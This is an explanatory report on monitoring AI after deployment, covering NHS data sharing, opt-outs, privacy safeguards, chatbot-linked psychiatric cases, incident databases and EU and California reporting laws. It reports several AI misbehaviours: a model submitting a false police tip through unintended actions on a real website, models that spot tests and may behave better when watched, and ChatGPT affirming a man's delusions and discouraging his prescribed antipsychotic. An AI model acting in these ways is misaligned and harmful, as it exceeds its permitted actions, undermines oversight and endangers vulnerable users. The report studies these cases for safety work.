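The NHS Federated Data Platform connects data that hospitals hold in different systems. Each participating trust controls its own version, and NHS England runs a national one (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). A group of companies led by Palantir, an American data company, supplies the software. According to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026), the government will begin looking for a replacement in the second half of 2027 and end the contract in 2029.

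A connected system called the National Data Integration Tenant handles data that NHS England collects from other organisations, including data that identify patients. According to the programme's risk assessment, only NHS staff could see identifiable information. Journalists later reported that some contractors could see it too, and the programme team confirmed this. In June 2026 the National Data Guardian (2026), an independent adviser on health data, said her office had not known about the contractors' access. NHS England apologised for the error but said the contractors needed access for specific technical reasons, which the National Data Guardian could not verify.

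Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reports that the minister called NHS England's mistake a documentation error that had not affected the Federated Data Platform's safeguards. Even if the safeguards were unaffected, the National Data Guardian had advised on a document that was wrong about who could see patients' data. She concluded that NHS data programmes must be treated as a "trust project", not simply a technical one.

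The government also wants a single patient record for England. Its Health Bill was still before Parliament on 1 December 2026, when PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* appeared. Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* says the health secretary would gain the power to make all parts of the NHS, including GPs, supply data. Regulations under the bill could also set aside the duty of confidentiality for data in the record, according to Hill Dickinson's *The Single Patient Record*.

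The record's initial purpose is direct care, and the bill creates no new powers for research or commercial access. But a national record would make it much easier to follow a patient from an AI result to a diagnosis, so ministers might later want to use it to monitor AI. Whether they could, and whether patients could refuse, would depend on rules that do not yet exist.

### Opt-out rates and public opinion

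On 31 May 2026, 5.62% of patients in England had a national opt-out, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. In a survey of 1,279 UK adults that month, 27% thought they had opted out, and another 36% did not know they could. Some of the 27% may have been thinking of the type 1 opt-out, or of the separate arrangements in other parts of the UK. But the gap between 5.62% and 27% is so large that many people must be mistaken about what the NHS may do with their data.

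Some people who opt out still support the use of patient data. Among respondents who said they had opted out, 42% supported using it to develop digital tools, compared with 35% of all respondents. The company involved also seems to affect whether people opt out. Of the respondents who remembered news stories about Palantir, 41% said the stories had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said the stories had not. These are stated intentions, and fewer people may act on them.

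The commission on AI regulation sought public views through its research partner, the Health Foundation, which held workshops with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Participants wanted continuous monitoring of AI after deployment and regulators who could intervene, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*.

In smaller focus groups for the commission, the charity coalition National Voices discussed data more directly with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities. The young people supported learning from AI errors, as long as this did not increase access to identifiable data. The carers worried about third parties and about uses of data beyond care. These groups cannot represent the whole public, but their views suggest that people may want both closer monitoring and tighter control of the records it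 requires.

### Technical safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | How it protects patients | Cost to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | A code replaces the NHS number in every dataset | An error in one NHS number breaks the link |
| Secure data environment | Approved analysts work on the records without taking them away | Approval and checks on results cause delays |
| Local processing | Each region analyses its own records and sends only totals | The central team cannot easily spot errors in the data |
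| Suppression of small counts | Published tables hide numbers that might identify someone | Rare harms may disappear |

Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace NHS numbers, are not anonymous. A man of 41 with breast cancer in a small town might be recognisable without his name. Someone also has to keep the key that links the codes to NHS numbers, because without it the NHS could not call patients back if it discovered that an AI tool had missed their tumours. A separate team can hold the key, so that analysts never see patients' names.

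A secure data environment is a controlled computer system in which staff check each table or chart before it leaves. This makes the underlying records harder to copy, but analysts may have to wait for approval again with every new question. Re-running an AI tool on old scans also takes much more computing power than counting diagnoses.

Local processing keeps records at each site, so a central team may be unable to recover them if a site loses them, as happened in the FAMOS study. It also makes it harder to follow patients who move. If a woman has a mammogram in Leeds and a biopsy in Bristol, neither region can connect the two unless they exchange identifiers or a national team links the records.

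### Ten regions with three harms each

Suppose an AI tool clears some scans that show cancer. Analysts would normally expect two serious diagnostic delays in each of ten regions, but this year each region has three. To protect patients' privacy, the regions replace every count from 1 to 4 with a star.

| | Expected delays | Actual delays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each region | 2 | 3 | * |
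| All ten regions | 20 | 30 | Ten stars |

Adding up the published tables shows only that there were between 10 and 40 delays, anywhere from half to twice the expected 20. The count for one region would not help much either, because chance alone produces three or more delays about one time in three when two are expected. But when 20 are expected, chance produces 30 or more only about one time in 46, so the national total of 30 deserves an investigation.

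The solution is to hide small numbers only when publishing the results. Each region sends its exact count to a national team in a secure data environment, which adds the counts and publishes the total of 30 without the regional figures. The team can also investigate whether the delays involved the same software version or make of scanner, which no region could easily do with three cases.

If the regions do not want the national team to see their individual counts, they can disguise the counts before sending them. For example, the first region adds a secret number, say 517, to its count, and the second subtracts 517 from its own. The team receives 520 and −514, which add up to the correct total of 6. However, the team cannot tell whether one of the regions has made a mistake.

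The team also has to make sure that the figures it later publishes don't identify patients. If it released the total and the counts for nine of the ten regions, anyone could work out the tenth by subtraction. If a weekly total rose from 30 to 31, a patient's neighbours might guess who the new case was. Publishing figures quarterly would reduce this risk, and the analysts could still check the data every week.

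### Opt-outs that hide harm to one group

Analysts lose little data if 5% of patients opt out at random, but opt-outs do more harm if they are concentrated in a particular group or among the patients whom AI serves worst. UKAuthority's *Most people support sharing health data for AI* reports a Health Foundation poll in which 39% of people in the lowest socioeconomic group did not want any of their health data used to develop AI, compared with 16% in the highest. Developing AI is a different purpose from monitoring it, and people who object in a poll may never opt out, but a similar gap in opt-outs would leave the lowest socioeconomic group underrepresented in monitoring data.

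In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 2 per 1,000 would normally develop an interval cancer and 40% opt out, far above the national rate.

| Women in the analysis | Expected interval cancers | Actual interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 20 | 32 |
| 6,000, if AI works equally badly for those who opt out | 12 | 19 |
| 6,000, if all the extra cancers are among those who opt out | 12 | 12 |

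With everyone's records, the excess is hard to explain by chance. If the women who opt out are typical of the group, the excess is still visible, but the evidence is weaker. In the last row, the excess disappears from the data because the women whom the AI failed had opted out. This could happen if, for instance, recent immigrants were more likely to opt out and the AI did worse for them because their earlier mammograms were abroad. Collecting more data from the women who remained would not reveal the problem.

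There is disagreement about how often opt-outs make a material difference to research. Tazare (2024), in *NHS national data opt outs*, used official figures on opt-outs by age, sex, region and deprivation, along with hypothetical examples, to discuss the consequences for research and planning. The privacy campaign group medConfidential argues in *GPDOO numbers* (2026) that if opt-outs had made a material difference, researchers using the pandemic data would have said so loudly. That is a fair point about large national analyses, but it is less reassuring about a small group, because a study that lacks the affected patients may show nothing unusual.

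An NHS body that already lawfully holds everyone's records could correct for opt-outs by calculating anonymous totals that include the people who opted out. This may well be legal, because the opt-out generally covers confidential information, not anonymous statistics. But some patients would feel cheated if they learned that the NHS had counted them after they refused. A less intrusive check would be to compare how many patients are missing from each group and warn readers when a group's result is unreliable.

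### Surveillance as a duty and as a pretext

Patients often cannot avoid clinical AI. Liu and Liu point out in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) that someone may decline an AI tool during a consultation and still wait in a queue ordered by AI. A health service that uses a tool on people who have not chosen it owes them a serious attempt to find out whether it harms them. It cannot do this properly without data on their outcomes, as the pelvic mesh affair showed. If an analyst sees only a code, an AI score and the date of a diagnosis, the loss of privacy is small compared with such harm.

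Opting out is also arguably unfair, because people who do so still benefit from safety checks that depend on other people's records. If too many people opt out, the checks stop working for everyone, perhaps first for the groups with the least data.

The opposing argument is that a safety team could justify collecting nearly everything in a patient's record, because income, ethnicity, mental health notes and family history could all help to explain why an AI tool fails for some patients. Once the NHS has built the database, other organisations will want to use it. medConfidential's *Health Bill* (2026) objects to a government direction that lets UK Biobank, a large research study, reuse GP data that the NHS had collected only for the pandemic. Participants have consented to the research, which weakens the objection, but the direction still extends the use of the data beyond the original emergency.

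Vendors make the problem harder. A safety team needs a list of the scans that an AI tool got wrong, each with the correct diagnosis. The same list is valuable training data for the vendor's next product and perhaps for its competitors' products, so a vendor could ask for it to repair a fault and also gain a commercial advantage. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that some researchers already use AI as an excuse to disregard patients' choices.

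Both sides could accept a fairly narrow system. An NHS team would hold the AI results and the few outcomes it needed, and vendors would normally receive only totals. If a vendor needed to see individual scans to repair a fault, its engineers could examine them inside a secure data environment, where the NHS would log what they opened. Using the scans to train a new product would require separate approval. These controls would slow some repairs, and the hospital might have to switch off a tool with a dangerous fault until it was repaired.

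Such limits would be more convincing in law than in a policy document. medConfidential wants Parliament to write the national opt-out into law. Another proposed change to the Health Bill would lift the duty of confidentiality only for putting information into the single patient record, so the usual rules would still apply to any later use. Without such protections, a future minister could more easily widen access to the monitoring data, and patients who had accepted safety checks might find that companies were using their records for something else.

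## What health monitoring offers to AI incident monitoring in general

Health records can reveal harm from AI that no hospital bought and no regulator approved. People with mental illness use general chatbots such as ChatGPT at home, and their psychiatrists sometimes record this in their notes. In most other fields, AI monitoring depends on news reports and what developers disclose about their own products. Some methods from drug and implant safety could improve monitoring in those fields, but others need conditions that are rare outside health care.

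### Chatbots in Danish psychiatric notes

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. Staff had written more than ten million notes on these patients between September 2022 and June 2025. As Petrova reports in *AI and mental health* (2026), the researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. They found 181 notes on 126 patients, and two of the researchers independently read every note.

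They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of them. Six had more suicidal thoughts or had asked the chatbot about ways to injure themselves, and five had used it to count calories in a way that aggravated an eating disorder. A few cases involved mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Chatbot use seemed constructive in 32 patients, for example by helping them understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

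The 38 cases among 54,000 patients, or 0.07%, do not give the rate of harm from chatbots. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbot use, so a case appears only if the patient brought it up and somebody wrote it down. Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot without trouble. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of their increase over time to greater awareness among staff, much as publicity sped up the diagnosis of narcolepsy in Finland.

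The study also does not show that chatbots made anyone ill. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep very little and spend the night talking to a chatbot, in which case the illness caused the chatbot use. The researchers accept that some patients might have got worse anyway.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

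| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients | About 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients possibly harmed | 38 (0.07%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Of these, with worse delusions or psychosis | 11 (0.02%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The Danish proportion in the third row is five times as high, mostly because the two teams counted different things. Bergson and colleagues looked only for psychosis, in patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. For delusions and psychosis alone, the difference between the two proportions is small enough that it could be due to chance.

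Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose chatbot use was neutral, such as looking up recipes. Patients may be particularly vulnerable early in psychosis. But when a patient has never been ill before, doctors may also look harder for a trigger and so write more about the chatbot.

### What single cases add

A case report can show what the chatbot wrote, which these searches could not. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in total over six nights. He gave his doctors a transcript in which ChatGPT told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." ChatGPT also discouraged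 him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness. The chatbot's part in his refusal of treatment is clearer, because he gave its advice as one of his reasons. He accepted olanzapine after doctors detained him in hospital.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), an American report, describes a woman who came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative through ChatGPT. Her belief too had other possible causes, including lack of sleep and a prescribed stimulant.

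The published literature describes few such patients. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 relevant articles. Only seven were about psychosis, and those were largely conceptual. Counts of published cases can also mislead. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of such accounts, numbers an expert letter and another review among its "cases".

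### A routine question about chatbot use

A registry study would first have to identify who uses chatbots. For six months, a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, asked new patients, "have you used an AI chatbot to consult it about mental health?" Of the 812 who answered, 245, or 30%, said yes, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026). The Danish notes mentioned a chatbot for only 126 of 54,000 patients, or 0.2%. The German patients answered later and had different illnesses, but a gap this large suggests that notes miss most chatbot use.

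Another 236 patients in Essen left the question blank. Diel and colleagues estimated from age, sex and diagnosis that about 30% of them were users too. That estimate is reassuring only if heavy users were no more reluctant to answer than other patients of the same age, sex and diagnosis.

To be useful for monitoring, a patient's answer about AI use would have to be recorded as a code, with the date, the product and how often the patient used it. Psychiatry has no standard way of asking patients about this. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking what patients use AI for, how attached they are to it, and how it affects their beliefs and daily life. The framework is meant mainly for teaching, and the answers would be hard to count.

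The number of patients needed depends on which patients the researchers ask about chatbot use. Suppose that 2.0% of psychiatric patients who don't use chatbots go into hospital with psychosis each year, compared with 2.5% of those who do. The formula from the breast screening example gives about 13,800 patients in each group. If 30% of the Danish region's 54,000 patients used chatbots, the region would have enough patients for both groups.

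But these patients are already ill, so it would be hard to tell whether chatbots had made them worse or whether the sickest patients used chatbots most. A better study would ask people about their chatbot use while they were well. But first episodes of psychosis are rare. If 25 in every 100,000 people normally have one each year and chatbot use raised this by a quarter, the study would need about 1.1 million chatbot users and as many non-users. Only a national system could follow that many people, and someone would still have to ask each of them about their chatbot use.

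New versions of a chatbot could help separate cause from effect, because users do not choose when the developer releases them. Analysts could compare the change in hospital admissions among known users with the change among other people, as Nagaratnam and colleagues did for stroke software. At Vanderbilt, doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT known for agreeing too readily with users. This is weaker evidence of an effect than it looks, because most cases would have come late anyway. The months after the release made up 57% of the study period, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness were probably growing.

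Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller system in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. Clinicians would send brief reports of suspected cases, patients could donate their transcripts, and researchers would link both to admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. They argue that transcripts alone are not enough because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. Someone might also lose sleep or friendships because of a chatbot that never produced an unsafe sentence.

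UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study at two Californian universities that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. Patients who share their logs may not be typical, so researchers could learn more from such a study about how harm develops than about how often it occurs.

### Incident databases built from news

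Most public counts of AI incidents come from the press. TIME reporter Booth (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, as Help Net Security reports in *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

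The OECD's monthly figure exceeds the other database's annual one largely because the OECD uses software to collect entries. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could have), and unrelated news. Out of about 1,000 events a day, roughly ten become entries, although the same page elsewhere gives an average of 30.

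The Danish study became one of these entries. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) explains the label by stating that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". But Aarhus University stressed in its own announcement that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. The entry also records 38 patients, seen over nearly three years, as one event dated February 2026.

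The software may count other events twice. It adds new articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event. A death that made the news in March and led to a lawsuit in October could appear as two incidents.

Like spontaneous reports, these databases lack a denominator, because they don't record how often people use AI. The AI Incident Database grew by 55% in 2025, but if people used AI twice as much that year, incidents per use fell by about a fifth. Journalists also cover some harms more than others. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some have received a shrinking share of coverage, possibly because journalists lost interest in them.

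The databases are still useful for noticing new kinds of harm, just as the first reports of clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine were. News stories described delusions among chatbot users before anyone searched psychiatric records for such cases.

### Developers' disclosures and a false police tip

Developers know far more than journalists about how people use their products. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin put at 560,000 people a week. Unlike the news counts, OpenAI's estimate has a denominator. But it comes from the company's own automated analysis of conversations, and OpenAI cannot see whether a doctor would agree or what happened to the users afterwards.

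The figure also has no expected rate to compare it with. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so some users would show signs of psychosis whatever the chatbot wrote. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, which include 0.01% of messages. The similarity means little, because the 0.013% is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and the 0.01% is a share of messages.

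Relying on developers also means waiting for them to notice incidents. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police system had marked the tip as spam, so the tip seems to have done little damage. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

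As with clinical AI, no single organisation had all the information. The police had the tip but did not know an AI had written it, and Anthropic had a record of its model's actions but did not check it in time. If the tip had carried a label identifying the model and its developer, the police could have complained the same day.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. It did so voluntarily, and it is unclear whether any outside body could have ordered the suspension quickly.

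### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Two laws now require some developers to report incidents to a public authority. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most powerful general models. California's SB 53 covers only developers of very large models.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most powerful general models | California, SB 53 |
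|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Use on the Act's high-risk list, or in certain regulated products | Normally more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| What to report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | The same | Mainly death or injury from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and dangerous deception of the developer |
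| Deadline | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 |

The dates in the first column are late because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, confirms that the other two sets of rules have already taken effect.

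SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that reinforced one patient's delusions would not normally meet any of SB 53's definitions. The false police tip probably would not have been reportable under either law, since it injured nobody and the police discarded it. Such near misses are valuable in other industries because they reveal a fault before it hurts someone.

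The EU definition is broader and could include a psychotic episode, because it covers serious harm to a person's health that AI causes directly or indirectly. But a developer can report only the incidents it learns about. If a user stops writing because he is in hospital, the developer sees only an inactive account.

### The analogy, feature by feature

Successful monitoring of drugs and implants combines several features. AI in general has some of them, usually in the hands of the developer.

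| Feature | Example from health | AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Common report format | Shared dictionary of drug reactions | OECD framework exists, but the public submission process is still in development |
| Denominator of use | Number of people vaccinated | Developers know it but publish little |
| Independent outcome source | Cancer registry, death certificates | Missing for most uses |
| Version identifier | Unique code for each implant | In developers' logs, seldom in the records of the person harmed |
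| Body with power to act | Regulator can withdraw a drug | EU regulators for some systems, otherwise mostly the developer |

A common format is the easiest of these to create and has received much of the effort. *AI Incidents* describes the OECD's shared definitions and reporting framework, which should let countries compare reports. But a common format achieves little on its own. In the American device database, reports on AI devices often lack basic details despite a standard form.

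An independent source of outcome data matters more, because it can reveal harm that nobody has connected with AI. It also guards against developers who assess their own products too favorably. Neither the manufacturer of the ASR hip nor the surgeons who used it could control how many second operations the registry later recorded. Few people harmed by general AI systems leave a comparable record. For example, an applicant whom screening software wrongly rejects gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant.

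Version identifiers are harder to obtain for AI systems than for implants. In the Vanderbilt notes, doctors named ChatGPT in 15 of the 28 cases, but a product name does not identify the model, which the company may replace several times a year. Patients may not know which model they used. If the patient consented, the developer could identify the model from its logs, which would be more reliable than asking a doctor to find out.

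Authorities differ in their power to act. EU authorities can order a company to withdraw or restrict a system. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports required by SB 53, but the law gives it no power to take a model off the market. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for large AI companies.

### A proposal to connect the data

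Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should join three kinds of information that different organisations now hold:

- **Model integration and use:** which industries and regions use a model, and how much. The companies that host models on their servers usually have this.
- **Application use:** what people do with a product built on the model, such as therapy or screening CVs. The product's developer has this.
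- **Incidents and impacts:** injuries, near misses and wider effects, such as changes in employment. These come from reports, surveys and official statistics.

In drug safety, the FDA combines individual doctors' observations with data on whole populations. AI incident monitoring could combine sources in a similar way. For example, a company hosting a chatbot might report that use in one region had doubled, the product developer might report that much of the growth was in conversations about mental health, and hospitals might report that admissions for psychosis had risen. Each report would be hard to interpret alone, but together they would give officials a reason to investigate.

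Governments could begin by asking companies to share data voluntarily, as British payment companies do when they send aggregated data to the national statistics office. If companies refused, legislation could compel them. Stein and colleagues also want AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to identify themselves and their developer, the kind of label the false tip lacked.

The proposal is weakest at establishing cause. Much of the data that Stein and colleagues list consists of totals by industry or region, which they suggest analysts could combine with other sources to infer causal connections. Even accurate totals can mislead. If psychosis admissions rose most where chatbot use rose most, the reason might be that young people, who use chatbots more and are at greater risk of psychosis, had moved there. The narcolepsy study was convincing because it linked each child's vaccination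 to that child's diagnosis. Doing the same for AI would mean linking personal conversations or account data to medical or employment records, which raises all the privacy problems of health data and some new ones.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem and several others. Companies regard usage data as commercially sensitive, and details of misuse could help criminals. Industry-funded monitoring may be of low quality. A model that anyone can download can run on thousands of private computers, where no host could supply usage data.

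Since 2024, governments have made more progress on incident reports than on the other two kinds of data. The EU and California now require reports from the largest developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop in May 2026. The workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal notifications to government. NIST planned to present a roadmap and discuss definitions of AI incidents, which suggests the basic terms were still unsettled.

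The American work also has a narrower purpose. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) traces it to the federal AI Action Plan, which calls for agencies to prepare for failures that could disrupt critical services. A team that quickly restores a broken service is useful, but it would not notice a slow rise in psychosis or unfair rejections.

Usage data may have become scarcer. The average score on an index of how much major model developers disclose fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI lists the effects of models after release among the major gaps in disclosure. None of the official steps described here connects usage, application and incident data in the way Stein and colleagues proposed.

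### Where the analogy breaks down

A mammography AI has one main use and one obvious outcome to check, while a general model may write a school essay, a legal contract or a false police tip. Each use would need its own outcome and comparison group, and most have neither. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) lists related difficulties in slides for the NIST workshop: failures depend on the setting, any update can introduce faults, and investigators often cannot work out why a model behaved as it did.

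A few fields outside health have good records of what went wrong. Aviation investigators examine accidents systematically, police record road crashes, and banks know which payments customers later reported as fraud. If operators in these fields logged which AI system they used, analysts could compare outcomes much as they would in a hospital. Nobody keeps an equivalent register for advice, companionship or office work, and building one for every use would be impractical and intrusive. Surveys or audits of random samples would be more realistic.

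People also have reasons to hide their use of AI. A hospital has little to gain from concealing which hip implant it used, but a fraudster who writes messages with a chatbot will not record doing so. Exposure data would therefore be missing in the cases that matter most.

A hip implant wears the same way whether or not an engineer is watching, but a language model that detects a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. During safety tests, some models have produced text saying that the situation looked like a test. This strengthens the case for monitoring real use, but analysts also cannot assume that a model behaves typically when it is visibly supervised. Outcomes that someone else records for another purpose are harder for a model to influence.

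Finally, registries detect problems from repeated cases, as they did with the ASR hip. The same approach could work for chatbot harms, which affect one person at a time, but it cannot work for the disasters that SB 53 addresses. Just one of those could kill more than 50 people, and no authority could wait for enough of them to calculate a rate.
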